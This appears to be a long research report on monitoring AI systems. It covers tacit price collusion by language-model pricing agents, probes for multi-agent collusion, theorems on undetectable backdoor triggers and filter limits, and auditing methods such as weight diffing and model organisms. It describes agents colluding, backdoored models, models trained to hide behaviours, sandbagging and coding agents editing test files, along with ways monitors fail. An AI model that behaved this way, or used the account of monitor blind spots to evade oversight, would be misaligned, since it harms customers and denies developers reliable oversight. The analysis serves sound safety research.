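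In the main experiment, GPT-4 agents settled on prices above the competitive level under both of the prompts Fish and colleagues tried, with 21 runs for each. One prompt repeated the instruction not to undermine profitability. It led to profits close to a monopolist's, and sometimes to prices above the monopoly level. The other included a reminder that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales, and it led to an average price of 1.69. In February 2026, GPT-5.2 agents with the profitability prompt charged 1.79 on average, with a median of 1.72. Their average profit was 27.2, about 43% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

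A user could hardly have predicted the effects of small changes in the instructions. Economic theory suggests that sellers who care less about future profits should compete harder. Fish and colleagues therefore told the agents that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit, but the average price fell only from 1.689 to 1.685. The agents' plans mentioned price wars more often than before.

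### What the pricing agents wrote

The GPT-4 agents' plans contained explicit remarks about keeping prices up, though these were rare. One plan included the advice to "avoid constantly undercutting the competitor prices to protect profit margins". Of 88,419 sentences in the plans, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one.

To find out whether the text affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulations to early rounds and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars. They also erased its other notes, so the comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of the sentence. Prices rose by 0.039 on average, or about 5% of a monopolist's markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by about the same amount. The written plans therefore influenced the agents' behavior, and a monitor reading them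 would have seen relevant information.

But each plan looks like ordinary business advice. A shopkeeper might avoid a price war without colluding with anyone. To tell whether 1.79 is too high, a monitor has to know what the price would have been under competition, which depends on the demand formula and on how the other seller would respond. Neither agent received the formula, but each saw its costs and both prices, so an economist who read the transcript might have become suspicious.

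In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) repeated the experiment with nine models and compared what the agents wrote with how they set prices. Their score is 0 when average profit is at the competitive level, 1 at the monopoly level, and negative below the competitive level.

| Model | Two sellers | Three sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
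| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Five other open models | all negative | all negative (four tested) |

The three-seller averages come from six runs each and vary a lot, so the order of the top models is uncertain. GPT-5's written reasoning referred to both rivals, and the price data showed that each seller's prices did depend on both of its rivals. The reasoning was faithful in that respect, but GPT-5's profits were still above the competitive level.

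The paper's results don't support its subtitle's claim that chain-of-thought monitoring "cannot detect" collusion. The Claude models wrote that they intended to cooperate and then priced accordingly, and Lee and Park acknowledge that a regulator could have identified the coordination from this text alone. They also didn't ask a monitor to pick out the collusive runs. Their results do show that a faithful chain of thought doesn't guarantee competitive prices.

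Neither Fish and colleagues nor Lee and Park examined the agents' activations, so their experiments can't show whether a probe would have found anything. They therefore don't establish that written reasoning and activations both fail to reveal misalignment.

### An effect that belongs to the group

There may be nothing about collusion for a probe to find in either agent. Suppose two sellers both follow the rule "charge what the other charged last time". If they both start at 1.47, the competitive price, they stay there. If they both start at 1.79, they stay above the competitive price. The rule is the same in both cases, and neither seller needs to represent an agreement or a competitive price. Either seller would also charge 1.47 against a rival that always charges 1.47.

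Evidence from real markets is consistent with this. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues. The study found that margins rose after both firms in a local market adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. An inspector who tested one firm's software on its own could easily have missed the effect.

It is still unclear how common such effects will be. In *Tacit Bidder-Side Collusion*, language models bidding in repeated auctions reached prices above the competitive level when there were few bidders, but behaved competitively as the number grew. In the theoretical model in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), high prices are harder to sustain when some agents are less patient than others. Real markets often have many sellers with different aims, which should make collusion harder. But many sellers may also use the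 same model, and *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) analyses how this could make collusion easier.

It is debatable whether the pricing agents are misaligned. Each merchant got the profit it asked for. The harm falls on customers, whom no one in the experiment asked the agents to consider. Under Rose and colleagues' definition, this would probably be collusion if a regulator judged the prices harmful, because they treat observing another agent's past actions as a form of communication. It may not be collusion under a standard that requires intent.

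### Probes on groups of agents

Rose and colleagues applied probes to groups of agents in other settings. They scored each agent's activations and combined the scores to judge whether the group was colluding. Their best methods separated colluding groups from honest ones with an AUROC of 1.00 on committee discussions where some agents had secret instructions to steer the vote.

Rose and colleagues also tested a setting in which nobody had told the agents to collude. Two agents had to accept or reject each other's work, but a software bug kept them from sending enough of it to be checked. They counted at least one agent as colluding in 229 of 480 rounds, but the coordination was explicit in the transcripts of only 2 of these. Probes trained on instructed collusion transferred only partially to settings like this one.

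Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, offer a likely reason. In the earlier committee tests, every colluder had an instruction to collude and no honest agent did, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction. Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the same instruction and refused. A probe built with Rose and colleagues' method did not distinguish the refusers from the colluders (AUROC 0.46). A new probe trained with the refusers as negative examples reached an AUROC of 1.00, but this fell to 0.61 when the instruction was removed from the agents' context.

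The activations did contain some information about the agents' choices. When agents with identical prompts could choose whether to join, a probe trained on their choices scored 0.73 with the instruction removed. Probes also identified agents whose collusive goal came from extra training rather than from a prompt, with an AUROC of 0.995. In all these cases, though, the agent had either decided to collude or acquired a goal of colluding. A pricing agent whose only goal is to avoid a price war may have done neither. A probe could then correctly find no collusion in either seller, even though their customers pay 1.79 instead of the competitive price of 1.47.

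## What has been proved about undetectable divergence

No monitor can distinguish two systems that give it identical evidence. Suppose an aligned system and a misaligned one produce the same text and the same activations in every run that a developer has observed. They differ only on inputs nobody has tried, or in their effects on the world. A short proof shows that no function of the observations can separate them:

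1. Let r be the complete record of the observed runs, and let m be any monitor, meaning any rule that turns a record into a verdict.
2. Both systems produce the record r, so the monitor gives both of them the verdict m(r).
3. One system is misaligned and the other is not, so m(r) is wrong about one of them.

The same holds if the systems behave randomly, as long as their records follow the same probability distribution. The monitor raises an alarm with the same probability, a, for both, so it misses the misaligned system with probability 1 − a and raises a false alarm about the aligned one with probability a. These error rates add up to 1, which is no better than random guessing. Since m can be any rule, a better probe or a more intelligent reader would not help.

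### What supplies the missing information

Such pairs are easy to construct. One example is two copies of a network in which one unit (one of the numbers the network computes) stays at zero on every test input. In one copy, the later layers ignore this unit, and in the other, they reverse the network's answer whenever the unit rises above zero. All the activations match on the test inputs, but the answers differ on any input that raises the unit above zero.

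Anyone with access to the weights, the fixed numbers set by training, can see this difference at once, because the unit's outgoing connections differ between the copies. The weights determine what any network would do on every input, including untried ones, but working out that behavior from them can be extremely hard. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) surveys the relevant theorems. Verifying even simple properties of a common type of network is NP-complete, which puts it among problems that computer scientists believe have no fast general solution. For systems that can carry out any computation, no algorithm can always decide whether a non-trivial alignment property holds on every input.

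New inputs help only if the two systems differ on at least one of them. If a model misbehaves on one input in 10,000, a test of 10,000 random inputs will miss the misbehavior 37% of the time, and a test of 30,000 will miss it 5% of the time. These figures assume that the developer draws test inputs from the same mix the model will receive in use.

Examining a model's weights or testing it on new inputs does not help when the difference is in the world outside the model, as with the bank's computer that resends slow requests. Only an external record, such as a customer's bank statement, would reveal the double charge.

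Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a version of the argument for tests that examine only behaviour. In one illustration, an agent has to cross a grid containing lava. Guardrails line the safe bridge in all 1,000 test layouts, so an agent that avoids lava and an agent that merely follows guardrails can both pass every test. Half the layouts in actual use have no guardrails, and the agent that follows guardrails fails in those. That agent need not be deceiving anyone, and its activations might reveal the problem, since it presumably represents guardrails where the other agent represents lava.

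Santos-Grueiro also proves a limit on how much an agent's behaviour can differ between tests and use. Let I be the mutual information, in nats, between what the agent observes and whether it is in a test or in use, with both equally likely. Then the probability of any action can differ between the two settings by at most √(2I). If guardrails are the only clue in the lava example, I is about 0.216 and the limit is about 66 percentage points. The actual difference would be 50 points if the agent fails in every layout without guardrails. More realistic tests reduce I, but cutting I to a quarter only halves the limit. In practice, the limit would probably still be too high to rule out a rare disaster.

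The theorem assumes that there are two possible systems that agree on the tests and differ elsewhere. It does not show how often training produces the bad one.

### A trigger that nobody can predict

The missing-information argument applies even to monitors with unlimited computing power. Other theorems concern information that is present but that no efficient procedure can extract. A procedure is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the problem.

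The theorem in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* relies on a *pseudorandom function*, a function selected by a short secret key whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. Let F_k be the function with key k, and let R be a function with truly random outputs. A tester, D, may request the outputs for any inputs it likes, and then answers 1 if it judges the function to be pseudorandom. F is pseudorandom if, for every efficient D,

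|Pr(D answers 1 when given F_k) − Pr(D answers 1 when given R)|

is negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial as the key gets longer. Such functions exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

Haralambiev defines a model that misbehaves on an input x exactly when the first bit of F_k(x) is 1, which happens for about half of all inputs. According to the theorem, no efficient predictor can predict whether the model will misbehave on a new input with accuracy more than negligibly above 50%, however many times it queries the model.

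The proof shows that a successful predictor would break the pseudorandom function. Suppose a predictor reached 60% accuracy. A tester with an unknown function G could use G to simulate the model, let the predictor learn from the simulation, and then try it on 1,000 new inputs. If G is pseudorandom, the predictor gets about 600 right. If G is truly random, the bits for the new inputs are independent coin flips, so it gets about 500 right, give or take about 16. The tester could then use the score to tell which kind of function G is, which no efficient tester can do, by the definition of a pseudorandom function.

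That proof is sound, but it covers only predictions made from the input alone. A corollary extends the conclusion to probes, on the grounds that the activations are an efficiently computable function of the input, so a probe on them is also an efficient predictor.

### Why the corollary about probes fails

Activations depend on the weights as well as the input, and this model's weights contain the key. In the proof, the tester has to score the predictor on new inputs without knowing any key. It could not score a probe this way, because it could not compute the activations that the probe reads.

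A toy network illustrates the difference. Its input is a row of eight switches, exactly one of which is on. Each switch has a weight of 0 or 1, set by a coin flip, and the unit u takes the weight of the switch that is on. The network misbehaves when u is 1. Another unit, v, is 1 for odd-numbered switches and doesn't affect the network's behavior. A developer has seen the network's behavior only for switches 1 to 4.

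| Switch that is on | u | v | Conduct | Seen by the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | misbehaves | yes |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | normal | yes |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | normal | yes |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | misbehaves | yes |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | normal | no |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | misbehaves | no |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | misbehaves | no |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | normal | no |

Someone who knows only which switch is on has no basis for predicting the last four rows, because a separate coin flip decided each one. Always guessing "normal" gets two of the four right, and so does guessing that odd-numbered switches cause misbehaviour. Averaged over all possible outcomes of the flips, any such rule scores 50%.

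A difference-in-means probe trained on the first four rows does much better. The average activation (u, v) is (1, 0.5) when the network misbehaves and (0, 0.5) when it doesn't, so the probe's direction is (1, 0). Its score is therefore u, and a threshold of 0.5 classifies all four new inputs correctly.

A pseudorandom function would replace the coin flips with a short key, which would let a network cover far more than eight inputs. But a network whose behavior depends on a hidden bit must still compute something that encodes that bit. If its hostile answers begin with "I" and its helpful ones with "Sure", its last layer must score these two words differently on the two kinds of input. Those scores are a nearly linear function of the final activations, so a linear probe at that layer could detect the trigger. That may be too late for a useful warning, but it is enough to refute the corollary.

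The corollary does hold for any layer whose activations don't yet depend on the key. A linear probe can also fail where a nonlinear one succeeds. Suppose the hidden bit is 1 exactly when two binary units differ. No linear threshold classifies more than three of the four combinations correctly, but a small nonlinear probe can classify all four. Haralambiev argues that nonlinear probes can't generalise to new inputs either, but this argument rests on the same confusion between predicting from the input and reading the activations.

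Haralambiev acknowledges the missing step in a note in the paper's appendix. The proof treats the network's internal computation as a black box, on the assumption that the weights effectively hide how it works. Haralambiev only conjectures that the result extends to monitors that can inspect the network's internals. Restoring the conclusion about probes would require assuming that no efficient algorithm can recover the trigger from the activations, even with labelled examples. The normal and misbehaving outputs would also have to be hard to tell apart, because otherwise the final activations would reveal the trigger.

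Nobody has shown that ordinary training satisfies this assumption. Haralambiev cites the probes' failure in the experiment on weight questions, but the trigger there was the question's topic, which anyone can recognise from the prompt. A probe trained on the Fanatic's own hostile and helpful responses, instead of on general self-reports, would very likely have succeeded.

The theorem also makes it harder to see how training would produce such a trigger. Training is itself an efficient learner, so if no efficient learner can pick up a pseudorandom rule from examples, training can't either. The rule would have to arise as a by-product of learning something else.

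Haralambiev suggests that learning to rationalise could have this effect, because a chain of thought lets a transformer do much longer computations than a single pass does. But being able to compute a complicated trigger doesn't make a model likely to acquire one. The paper lists the actual complexity of rationalised triggers as an open question.

### A game between an attacker and a defender

A different theorem does cover monitors that can see everything inside a network. It comes from *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024), which studies *backdoors*, changes that make a model behave differently on a secret trigger and normally almost everywhere else. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which produced the work, was interested in backdoors because training might also leave a model that behaves well on nearly all training inputs and badly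 on a few rare ones. The attacker in the paper's game stands in for that training process.

The game concerns functions that answer 0 or 1, all from some agreed class, such as decision trees below a certain size:

1. The attacker chooses an original function f from the class and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance draws the trigger, x*, from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses an altered function f* from the same class. It must differ from f on x*, but on at most a share ε of inputs overall.
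4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to decide which it is. The defender sees the function's complete description and can run it on other inputs.

Defence is possible because the trigger is random. An attacker who could choose the trigger would find two functions that agree on almost every input, and pick an input on which they differ. The defender would then have no way to tell which function was the original. In this game the defender judges one input at a time, because finding a flaw without being given an input can be even harder. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022, under cryptographic assumptions, that a model's trainer can plant a flaw that no efficient inspection of the finished model reveals.

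If the defender has unlimited computing power, the outcome depends on how flexible the class of functions is. The usual measure of flexibility is the *VC dimension*, d, the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. For neural networks, d is similar to the number of parameters. The defender can win almost every time if ε is small compared with 1/d, but not otherwise.

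The defender wins by learning the function again from a small sample. Suppose d is 1,000 and the altered function differs from the original on one input in a million. The defender runs the function it received on 200,000 random inputs and uses only those answers to predict the answer on the suspicious input. The sample has about an 18% chance of including an altered input. If it doesn't, it contains only answers that the original function would also have given, and the best prediction method errs on about 0.5% of random inputs. The defender repeats this with fresh samples, takes a majority vote, and raises an alarm if the vote differs from the function's actual answer. With enough repetitions, the defender provably loses less than about 1.5% of the time.

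This prediction method takes far too long to run in practice. But if an efficient algorithm can learn every function in the class from examples, the defender can use that algorithm instead. An efficient defence doesn't always mean that efficient learning is possible, and for decision trees, defence can be much faster than learning.

A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to its input until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. If the inputs are uniformly random, about one in a billion reaches any given leaf 30 tests down, so a tree with 1,000 leaves sends fewer than one input in a million that deep. If an original and an altered tree of this size give conflicting answers on the trigger but differ on at most one input in 2⁶⁰, the trigger's paths through the two trees must contain at least 60 tests between them, because every input that matches the trigger on all those tests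 also gets conflicting answers. The trigger is random, so its path in the original tree almost certainly has fewer than 30 tests. Its path in the altered tree must then have more than 30, so the defender can detect the trigger by counting the tests.

Christiano and colleagues call this a *mechanistic* defence, because it examines how the function reached its answer without running it on other inputs. Activation monitors take a similar approach, but looking for unusual activity isn't always enough. Thomas Read found a logical formula whose answer is altered on a single input, yet even on that input every gate receives only common combinations of signals. A monitor that checked each gate separately would detect nothing unusual. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes the anomaly, which suggests that a defender may have to reorganise a computation before inspecting it.

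### When full access is not enough

If the game is played with Boolean circuits that can be of any polynomial size, no efficient defender can do more than negligibly better than guessing. Boolean circuits are networks of simple logic gates and are about as expressive as neural networks. The proof assumes that one-way functions and *indistinguishability obfuscation* exist. The latter is an efficient way to rewrite programs so that, if two programs behave the same, nobody can efficiently tell their rewritten versions apart.

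The defender in this theorem can compute every internal value of the circuit on the input in question, so the result applies to monitors that read activations as well as those that read only the output. This is consistent with the toy network, in which a known bit separated good conduct from bad and a probe could learn to read it. In the theorem, the defender can read the circuit's answer but has to work out whether the original circuit would have given the same one. The original's answers look random too, so the altered answer doesn't stand out.

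The theorem may not apply to a single pass through a transformer. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether efficient defence is possible for shallow circuits, in which the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's size. A single pass through a standard transformer is in this class. A model that writes a long chain of thought can go beyond this class, but part of its computation then takes place in text, where a reasoning monitor could read it, though not necessarily interpret it.

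### Filters and altered training data

Reasoning monitors face separate limits because they read only text. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) studies filters that read a model's prompts or outputs but not its internals. It assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are messages that are quick to lock but take a set amount of computation to open.

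Ball and colleagues' main theorem says that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there are a model and a source of harmful prompts for which no filter that runs significantly faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones. This speed restriction is realistic because developers usually want a monitor to use much less compute than the model it monitors. Ball and colleagues also argue that developers would have to work out how to align a filter as powerful as the model.

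Another of their theorems applies to outputs, so it bears more directly on reasoning monitors. For any model, there is a second model whose outputs are harmful by some standard, yet no efficient filter can distinguish them from the original model's outputs. This holds even for filters that run longer than the model. But the theorem guarantees only that some such standard exists, and Ball and colleagues note that filtering is trivial if harm is easy to recognise. The hard cases resemble a long business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering a company away from certain kinds of client.

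Ball and colleagues conclude that developers can't achieve safety with filters that lack access to a model's architecture and weights. Their theorems don't show that such access would be enough. A later paper, *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026), extends this work to systems that combine filters with training that makes bad outputs less likely but not impossible.

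In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) prove a statistical limit on detection that doesn't depend on cryptography. Their detector has to decide whether someone altered part of a model's training data. It receives the trained weights, from which it could compute any activations, and some examples known to be clean. It must also be universal, meaning it must work for every possible kind of clean data and every substantially different kind of altered data.

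If there are infinitely many possible training examples, any such detector is no better than guessing in the worst case, even if it also gets the full training set and an exact description of clean data. If the number of possible examples is finite, a universal detector needs a minimum amount of training data. For an error rate of 10%, Pichler and colleagues calculate a minimum of about 10 examples for a small table of flower measurements, 10⁹ for a table of census records, and 10⁹⁴² for small images of handwritten digits.

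These numbers are so large because the detector has to be universal. If a detector is built with knowledge of what both clean and altered data look like, detection becomes an ordinary statistical test, which can succeed with few examples. Pichler and colleagues therefore say that detection can work in specific scenarios, and that a detector needs assumptions about its target. A developer who trains a probe makes such an assumption by choosing labelled examples of misalignment. Pichler and colleagues also observe that almost all published defences report results only on altered models, so their false-alarm rates on clean models are unknown.

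### Whether worst cases matter for trained models

The impossibility theorems show that some model, function or dataset defeats every monitor of a certain kind. They give no estimate of how often one arises in ordinary training, and researchers disagree about how much this limits the theorems' relevance.

Ball and colleagues accept that the models in their proofs are contrived, but they point out that weaknesses in cryptography have often seemed artificial until someone exploited them. In 2016, an attacker stole more than $60 million from programs on the Ethereum network through a flaw that people had regarded as only theoretical. The comparison works well for filters that have to stop malicious users, because they search for weaknesses. It is less persuasive for misalignment that arises without any attempt to evade monitoring, since nobody is searching for the worst case.

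Haralambiev thinks that ordinary training may find such a network anyway. Part of the argument is that pseudorandom triggers are unpredictable on typical inputs, not just on a few strange ones. This is correct about inputs, but the theorem still begins with a network that someone chose because it has such a trigger. The other part is that training for coherence makes such networks an "attractor", pushing models away from simple triggers and towards complex ones. If true, this would answer the objection, but the experiment on weight questions used one simple trigger and did not measure whether training made it more complex.

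Christiano and colleagues take a middle position. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like the circuits in their proof, but find it much more plausible that it produces networks that are obfuscated in an informal sense. People still struggle to work out what trained networks compute, so a monitor could fail even without a cryptographic barrier. But informal obfuscation, unlike a cryptographic barrier, may be overcome with better tools.

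The game's encouraging results may not carry over to trained models either. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* explains that the defence by learning and voting works because the trigger is random. In a trained model, the conditions for misconduct depend on the model's reasoning and on how it was trained. If a developer trained fresh copies to vote, they might all have the original's fault, because they would get the same kind of training that produced it. ARC expects mechanistic defences to transfer better but has few examples of them.

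A developer also has a record of how the model was made, which the defender in the game lacks. In the proof about circuits, a defender who knew the attacker's secret key could easily detect the trigger. A model's training data and intermediate versions might help in a similar way. ARC suggests that this information could make detection feasible even in the worst case, though no one has proved it yet.

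How much the theorems matter also depends on what a developer claims. Großmann argues that worst-case analysis is appropriate when someone asks for a general guarantee, because a guarantee has to cover rare and difficult cases. The theorems are a strong reason to reject a claim that some efficient monitor works on every possible network, but only weak evidence against a claim that a monitor works on one particular network. Developers have to test the narrower claim on the network itself.

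ARC's own research reflects both sides of the dispute. *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* concedes that a contrived pair of indistinguishable mechanisms might interest only theorists, but considers the possibility important for ARC's work and discusses four ways to detect sensor tampering even if such pairs exist. *Competing with sampling* describes how ARC reorganised its research in 2025 around the more concrete goal of understanding a network's outputs better than random sampling allows. A method that could use the weights to estimate the rate of rare misconduct with less computation than random testing needs would provide some of the information missing when two systems look the same on every observed input.

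## Evidence that can expose a shared error

To find out when a reasoning monitor and an activation monitor agree but are both wrong, a developer needs evidence that would look different if the monitors were wrong. A third reading of the same transcript and activations is unlikely to provide it. Each of the main kinds of evidence can expose some of the ways both monitors fail, but not others.

| Evidence | Joint failures it can expose | What it leaves hidden |
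|---|---|---|
| Outcomes checked against records the model did not write | False beliefs about the world, harm that the model's reasoning justifies, harm from several agents together | Harm that no record captures, and why the model caused it |
| Runs that differ in one factor | Influences the reasoning omits, reflexes, false premises in a prompt | Factors nobody thought to change |
| Interventions on activations | Probes that track a confounder, readouts that repeat the model's own account | Mechanisms with a backup, and whether the conduct does harm |
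| Weights before and after training | Conduct that training added on inputs nobody has tried | Faults the original model already had, and effects outside the model |
| Training history | Rewards and examples that favoured misconduct | What the model learned from them |
| Model organisms | Planted flaws that a given pair of monitors misses | Flaws unlike the planted ones |

### Checking outcomes against outside records

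The coding agent that repaired the billing program believed the repair was safe, and all its tests passed. The bank's statements would have shown the double charges. The agent didn't write those statements, so its false belief could not affect them.

Suppose the developer compares 300 randomly chosen payments with the statements and finds no double charge. If the true rate of double charges is p, the chance of n clean checks in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still give this result 5% of the time solves

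(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so p is about 3/n. With 300 clean checks, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the program double-charges at most about 1% of payments. If it handles a million payments a month, there could still be about 10,000 double charges a month. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 would take 30,000 clean checks.

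The payments must be a random sample of real use. If all 300 came from the middle of the month, they would provide no evidence about payments at midnight on the last day, and the developer would have to sample those separately. The check must also detect failures. If it detects only a share s of them, the bound becomes 3/(sn), so a check that detects half of the double charges gives a bound of 2% instead of 1%. A check that misses all the shared failures, as the monitors do, gives no bound.

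Logs of an agent's actions can also serve as outside records. *Hodoscope* (2026) used fixed rules to identify clear misconduct by coding agents, such as changing a test file or looking up the correct fix in the project's version history. These rules depend on what the agent did, regardless of the reason it gave. They match only the patterns somebody wrote down, so they give a minimum count of misconduct.

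Outside knowledge can expose an error even when nothing in the model's internals reveals it. Smith and colleagues imagine a model that is only an enormous table of stored answers, some of them false. No pattern in the table would distinguish the false answers, but someone who knew the right ones could spot them.

A reader that doesn't share the model's error can sometimes expose it. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked models developed in China 90 politically sensitive questions. They assumed that a text monitor from the same country would accept the false answers, and labelled the answers with Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Their probes separated deceptive answers from truthful ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model, so in this case only the text monitor would have failed. But they used only the answers that Haiku labelled with the most confidence, discarding 81% to 92%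 of each model's answers.

### Estimating what both monitors missed

A developer with two monitors might try to estimate how many cases both missed by *capture-recapture*, a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose one monitor flags 40 cases of misconduct and another flags 30, with 20 on both lists, and the developer confirms that all of them are real. The second monitor caught 20 of the first one's 40 cases, or half. If it catches half of all cases, its 30 are half of the total:

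40 × 30 / 20 = 60.

The two lists contain 50 different cases, so about 10 remain undetected.

Now suppose there are 40 more cases that neither monitor can detect. The true total is then 100, and 50 cases are undetected instead of 10. The developer still sees counts of 40, 30 and 20, so the estimate is still 60, and the developer cannot tell from the counts that it is wrong.

The calculation assumes that the monitors miss cases independently, which is false when they share a blind spot. The dependence need not be very strong to mislead the developer this badly. In the example with 100 cases, the correlation between the monitors' misses is 0.36, not far above the 0.28 that Gorbett and colleagues measured between probes on different models.

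Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested the method on a related problem, estimating how many AI agent actions were missing from all of several incomplete logs. In a live system whose logging repeatedly crashed and restarted, the 95% interval contained the true count in 269 of 277 runs. In simulations, coverage fell to 76% when some actions went through a channel that no log itemised, and to 19% when the chance of losing a record depended on the action. These failures were not visible in the estimates, so Theodoro recommends reviewing the system's design to check whether the method's conditions hold.

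A safer approach for monitors is to use another method to check a random sample of the cases that both monitors cleared. If that check finds no misses in n cases, the 3/n bound applies directly to the rate of shared misses.

### Changing one factor at a time

If the written reasoning omits an influence, a tester can still find it by changing that factor and leaving the rest of the prompt alone. One way to measure the effect is the excess fraction, which this report applied earlier to the patient's sex. These tests don't depend on the model's description of its own reasoning, so their results can contradict both monitors.

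*Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks*, by Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues, takes a similar approach to building tests for monitors: it reruns models to find out what they tend to do. In one task, a monitor is given part of Qwen3-32B's reasoning and predicts whether the model is about to stop. The researchers labeled each example by generating 50 continuations from the same point, and kept it only if at least 45 agreed. They also balanced the two classes by length, since long reasoning is more likely to be near its end. GPT-5.2, given the text and asked for a yes or no answer, predicted almost every time that the model would stop. Probes trained on different kinds of problems reached AUROCs above 0.90.

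Another of their tasks comes closer to a joint failure. The monitor has to judge whether an answer is one the model rarely gives, and most methods scored close to chance, whether they used the text or the activations. Ivanova and colleagues don't know whether their probes missed a signal in the activations or there was no usable signal. Rarity is a harmless property, but the task shows that rerunning the model can establish a fact that both kinds of monitor miss.

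A tester has to think of the right factor to change. In tests of what a model believes, the new prompt may also change the belief, as when Gemini took itself for Qwen.

### Intervening on activations

Researchers can test whether the network uses what a probe detects by removing the probe's direction from the activations, as in the experiment on insecure code, or by adding more of it. If the model's behavior doesn't change, the probe may be tracking a confounder or re-encoding the model's own words.

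Almost any large disturbance changes a model's output somewhat, so the result needs a comparison with random directions of the same size. If the probe's direction had no special role, it would have a larger effect than all of 19 random directions only one time in 20. With five random directions, as in that experiment, it would come first one time in six. Directions for unrelated subjects are a harder comparison, because they have a meaning the network can use.

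As with the appeals to authority, a null result may only mean that another part of the network does the same job. A positive result doesn't show whether a belief is true. If a researcher removes the direction for "this repair is safe" and the billing agent stops submitting the repair, that is good evidence only that the belief drives the agent's conduct.

### Comparing a model with its earlier self

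If a developer has a copy of the model from before some extra training, comparing the two versions' weights may reveal what the training added, including behavior on inputs nobody has tried.

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested this on versions of Qwen3.5-4B with hidden behaviours that appear only on a trigger. Their weight-based method works in three steps:

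1. Subtract the original weights from the new ones.
2. Find the main directions of the difference at each layer.
3. Translate each direction into a ranked list of words.

If training taught a model to bring up whales in response to a secret phrase, the method should list "whale" near the top, even if nobody has found the phrase. The best version of the method ranked a word naming the hidden behaviour in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings. But the researchers knew which word to look for, whereas a real auditor would have to recognise it among unrelated words. Every method they tested failed in some settings.

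Such comparisons need a harmless model as a control. *SilentCall* (2026) explains that extra training always moves the weights, so movement alone is not evidence of misalignment. The study trained its control with the same recipe on only the harmless half of the data. At both model sizes tested, the weights moved further in the model whose training included the harmful half. Activations on ordinary prompts clearly separated the two models at 8 billion parameters, but only barely at 4 billion. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained controls on the same prompts with normal answers, and found that two of their apparent detections were false. In one case, the weights pointed to the trigger just as strongly in a control that had seen the trigger but had no hidden behaviour.

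Comparing outputs is simpler, but it finds only differences that show up on the prompts used. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) describes two methods that both detected harmful advice from a model with emergent misalignment. Both missed another model's hidden assumption that its user was female, because the assumption rarely affected its answers to the 1,000 test prompts. Instead, they detected that its answers had become shorter and less detailed, a real but irrelevant change. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the probabilities that two models assign to each next token. On models with planted biases, one pass found words related to about a third of them.

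All these experiments involve brief extra training on a known model. If a fault develops gradually during a model's main training, the difference in weights will also reflect everything else the model learned.

The training history can help narrow the search. If the billing agent's reward had depended only on passing tests, a developer would have good reason to suspect that training had produced its false belief. But knowing what a model was trained on doesn't establish what it learned. Smith and colleagues cite work by Slocum and colleagues (2025), who trained models on invented documents to give them false beliefs. This worked only some of the time, and implausible beliefs were harder to implant.

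### How often auditors find a planted flaw

Researchers know a model organism's flaw in advance, so they can count how often a method misses it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery and opposition to AI regulation. They combined two ways of training each behaviour with two ways of training the model not to confess, which gave 56 models. An AI investigator then examined each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

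The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone. The best additional tool, which generated many varied texts for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that used activations helped on some models but did worse overall than the best prompting tools. One activation tool, which pushed the activations towards honesty, reduced success to 22.3%.

The best tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, but gave only modest gains on models that had learned from demonstrations. A miss rate measured on one set of model organisms may therefore poorly predict the miss rate on another set, or on faults that nobody planted.

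### Verifying that a model is lying

To measure how often a lie detector misses lies, researchers also need to know that the model organism is lying. A model trained to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) surveyed seven families of openly available model organisms and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be contradicting. The makers of one family had written that their models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging" (deliberately underperforming).

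Llama 3.3 70B, a commonly used base model, was part of the problem. With no extra training, it falsely confessed to hidden behaviours on 17.5% to 20% of questions, compared with at most 2.5% for two Qwen models.

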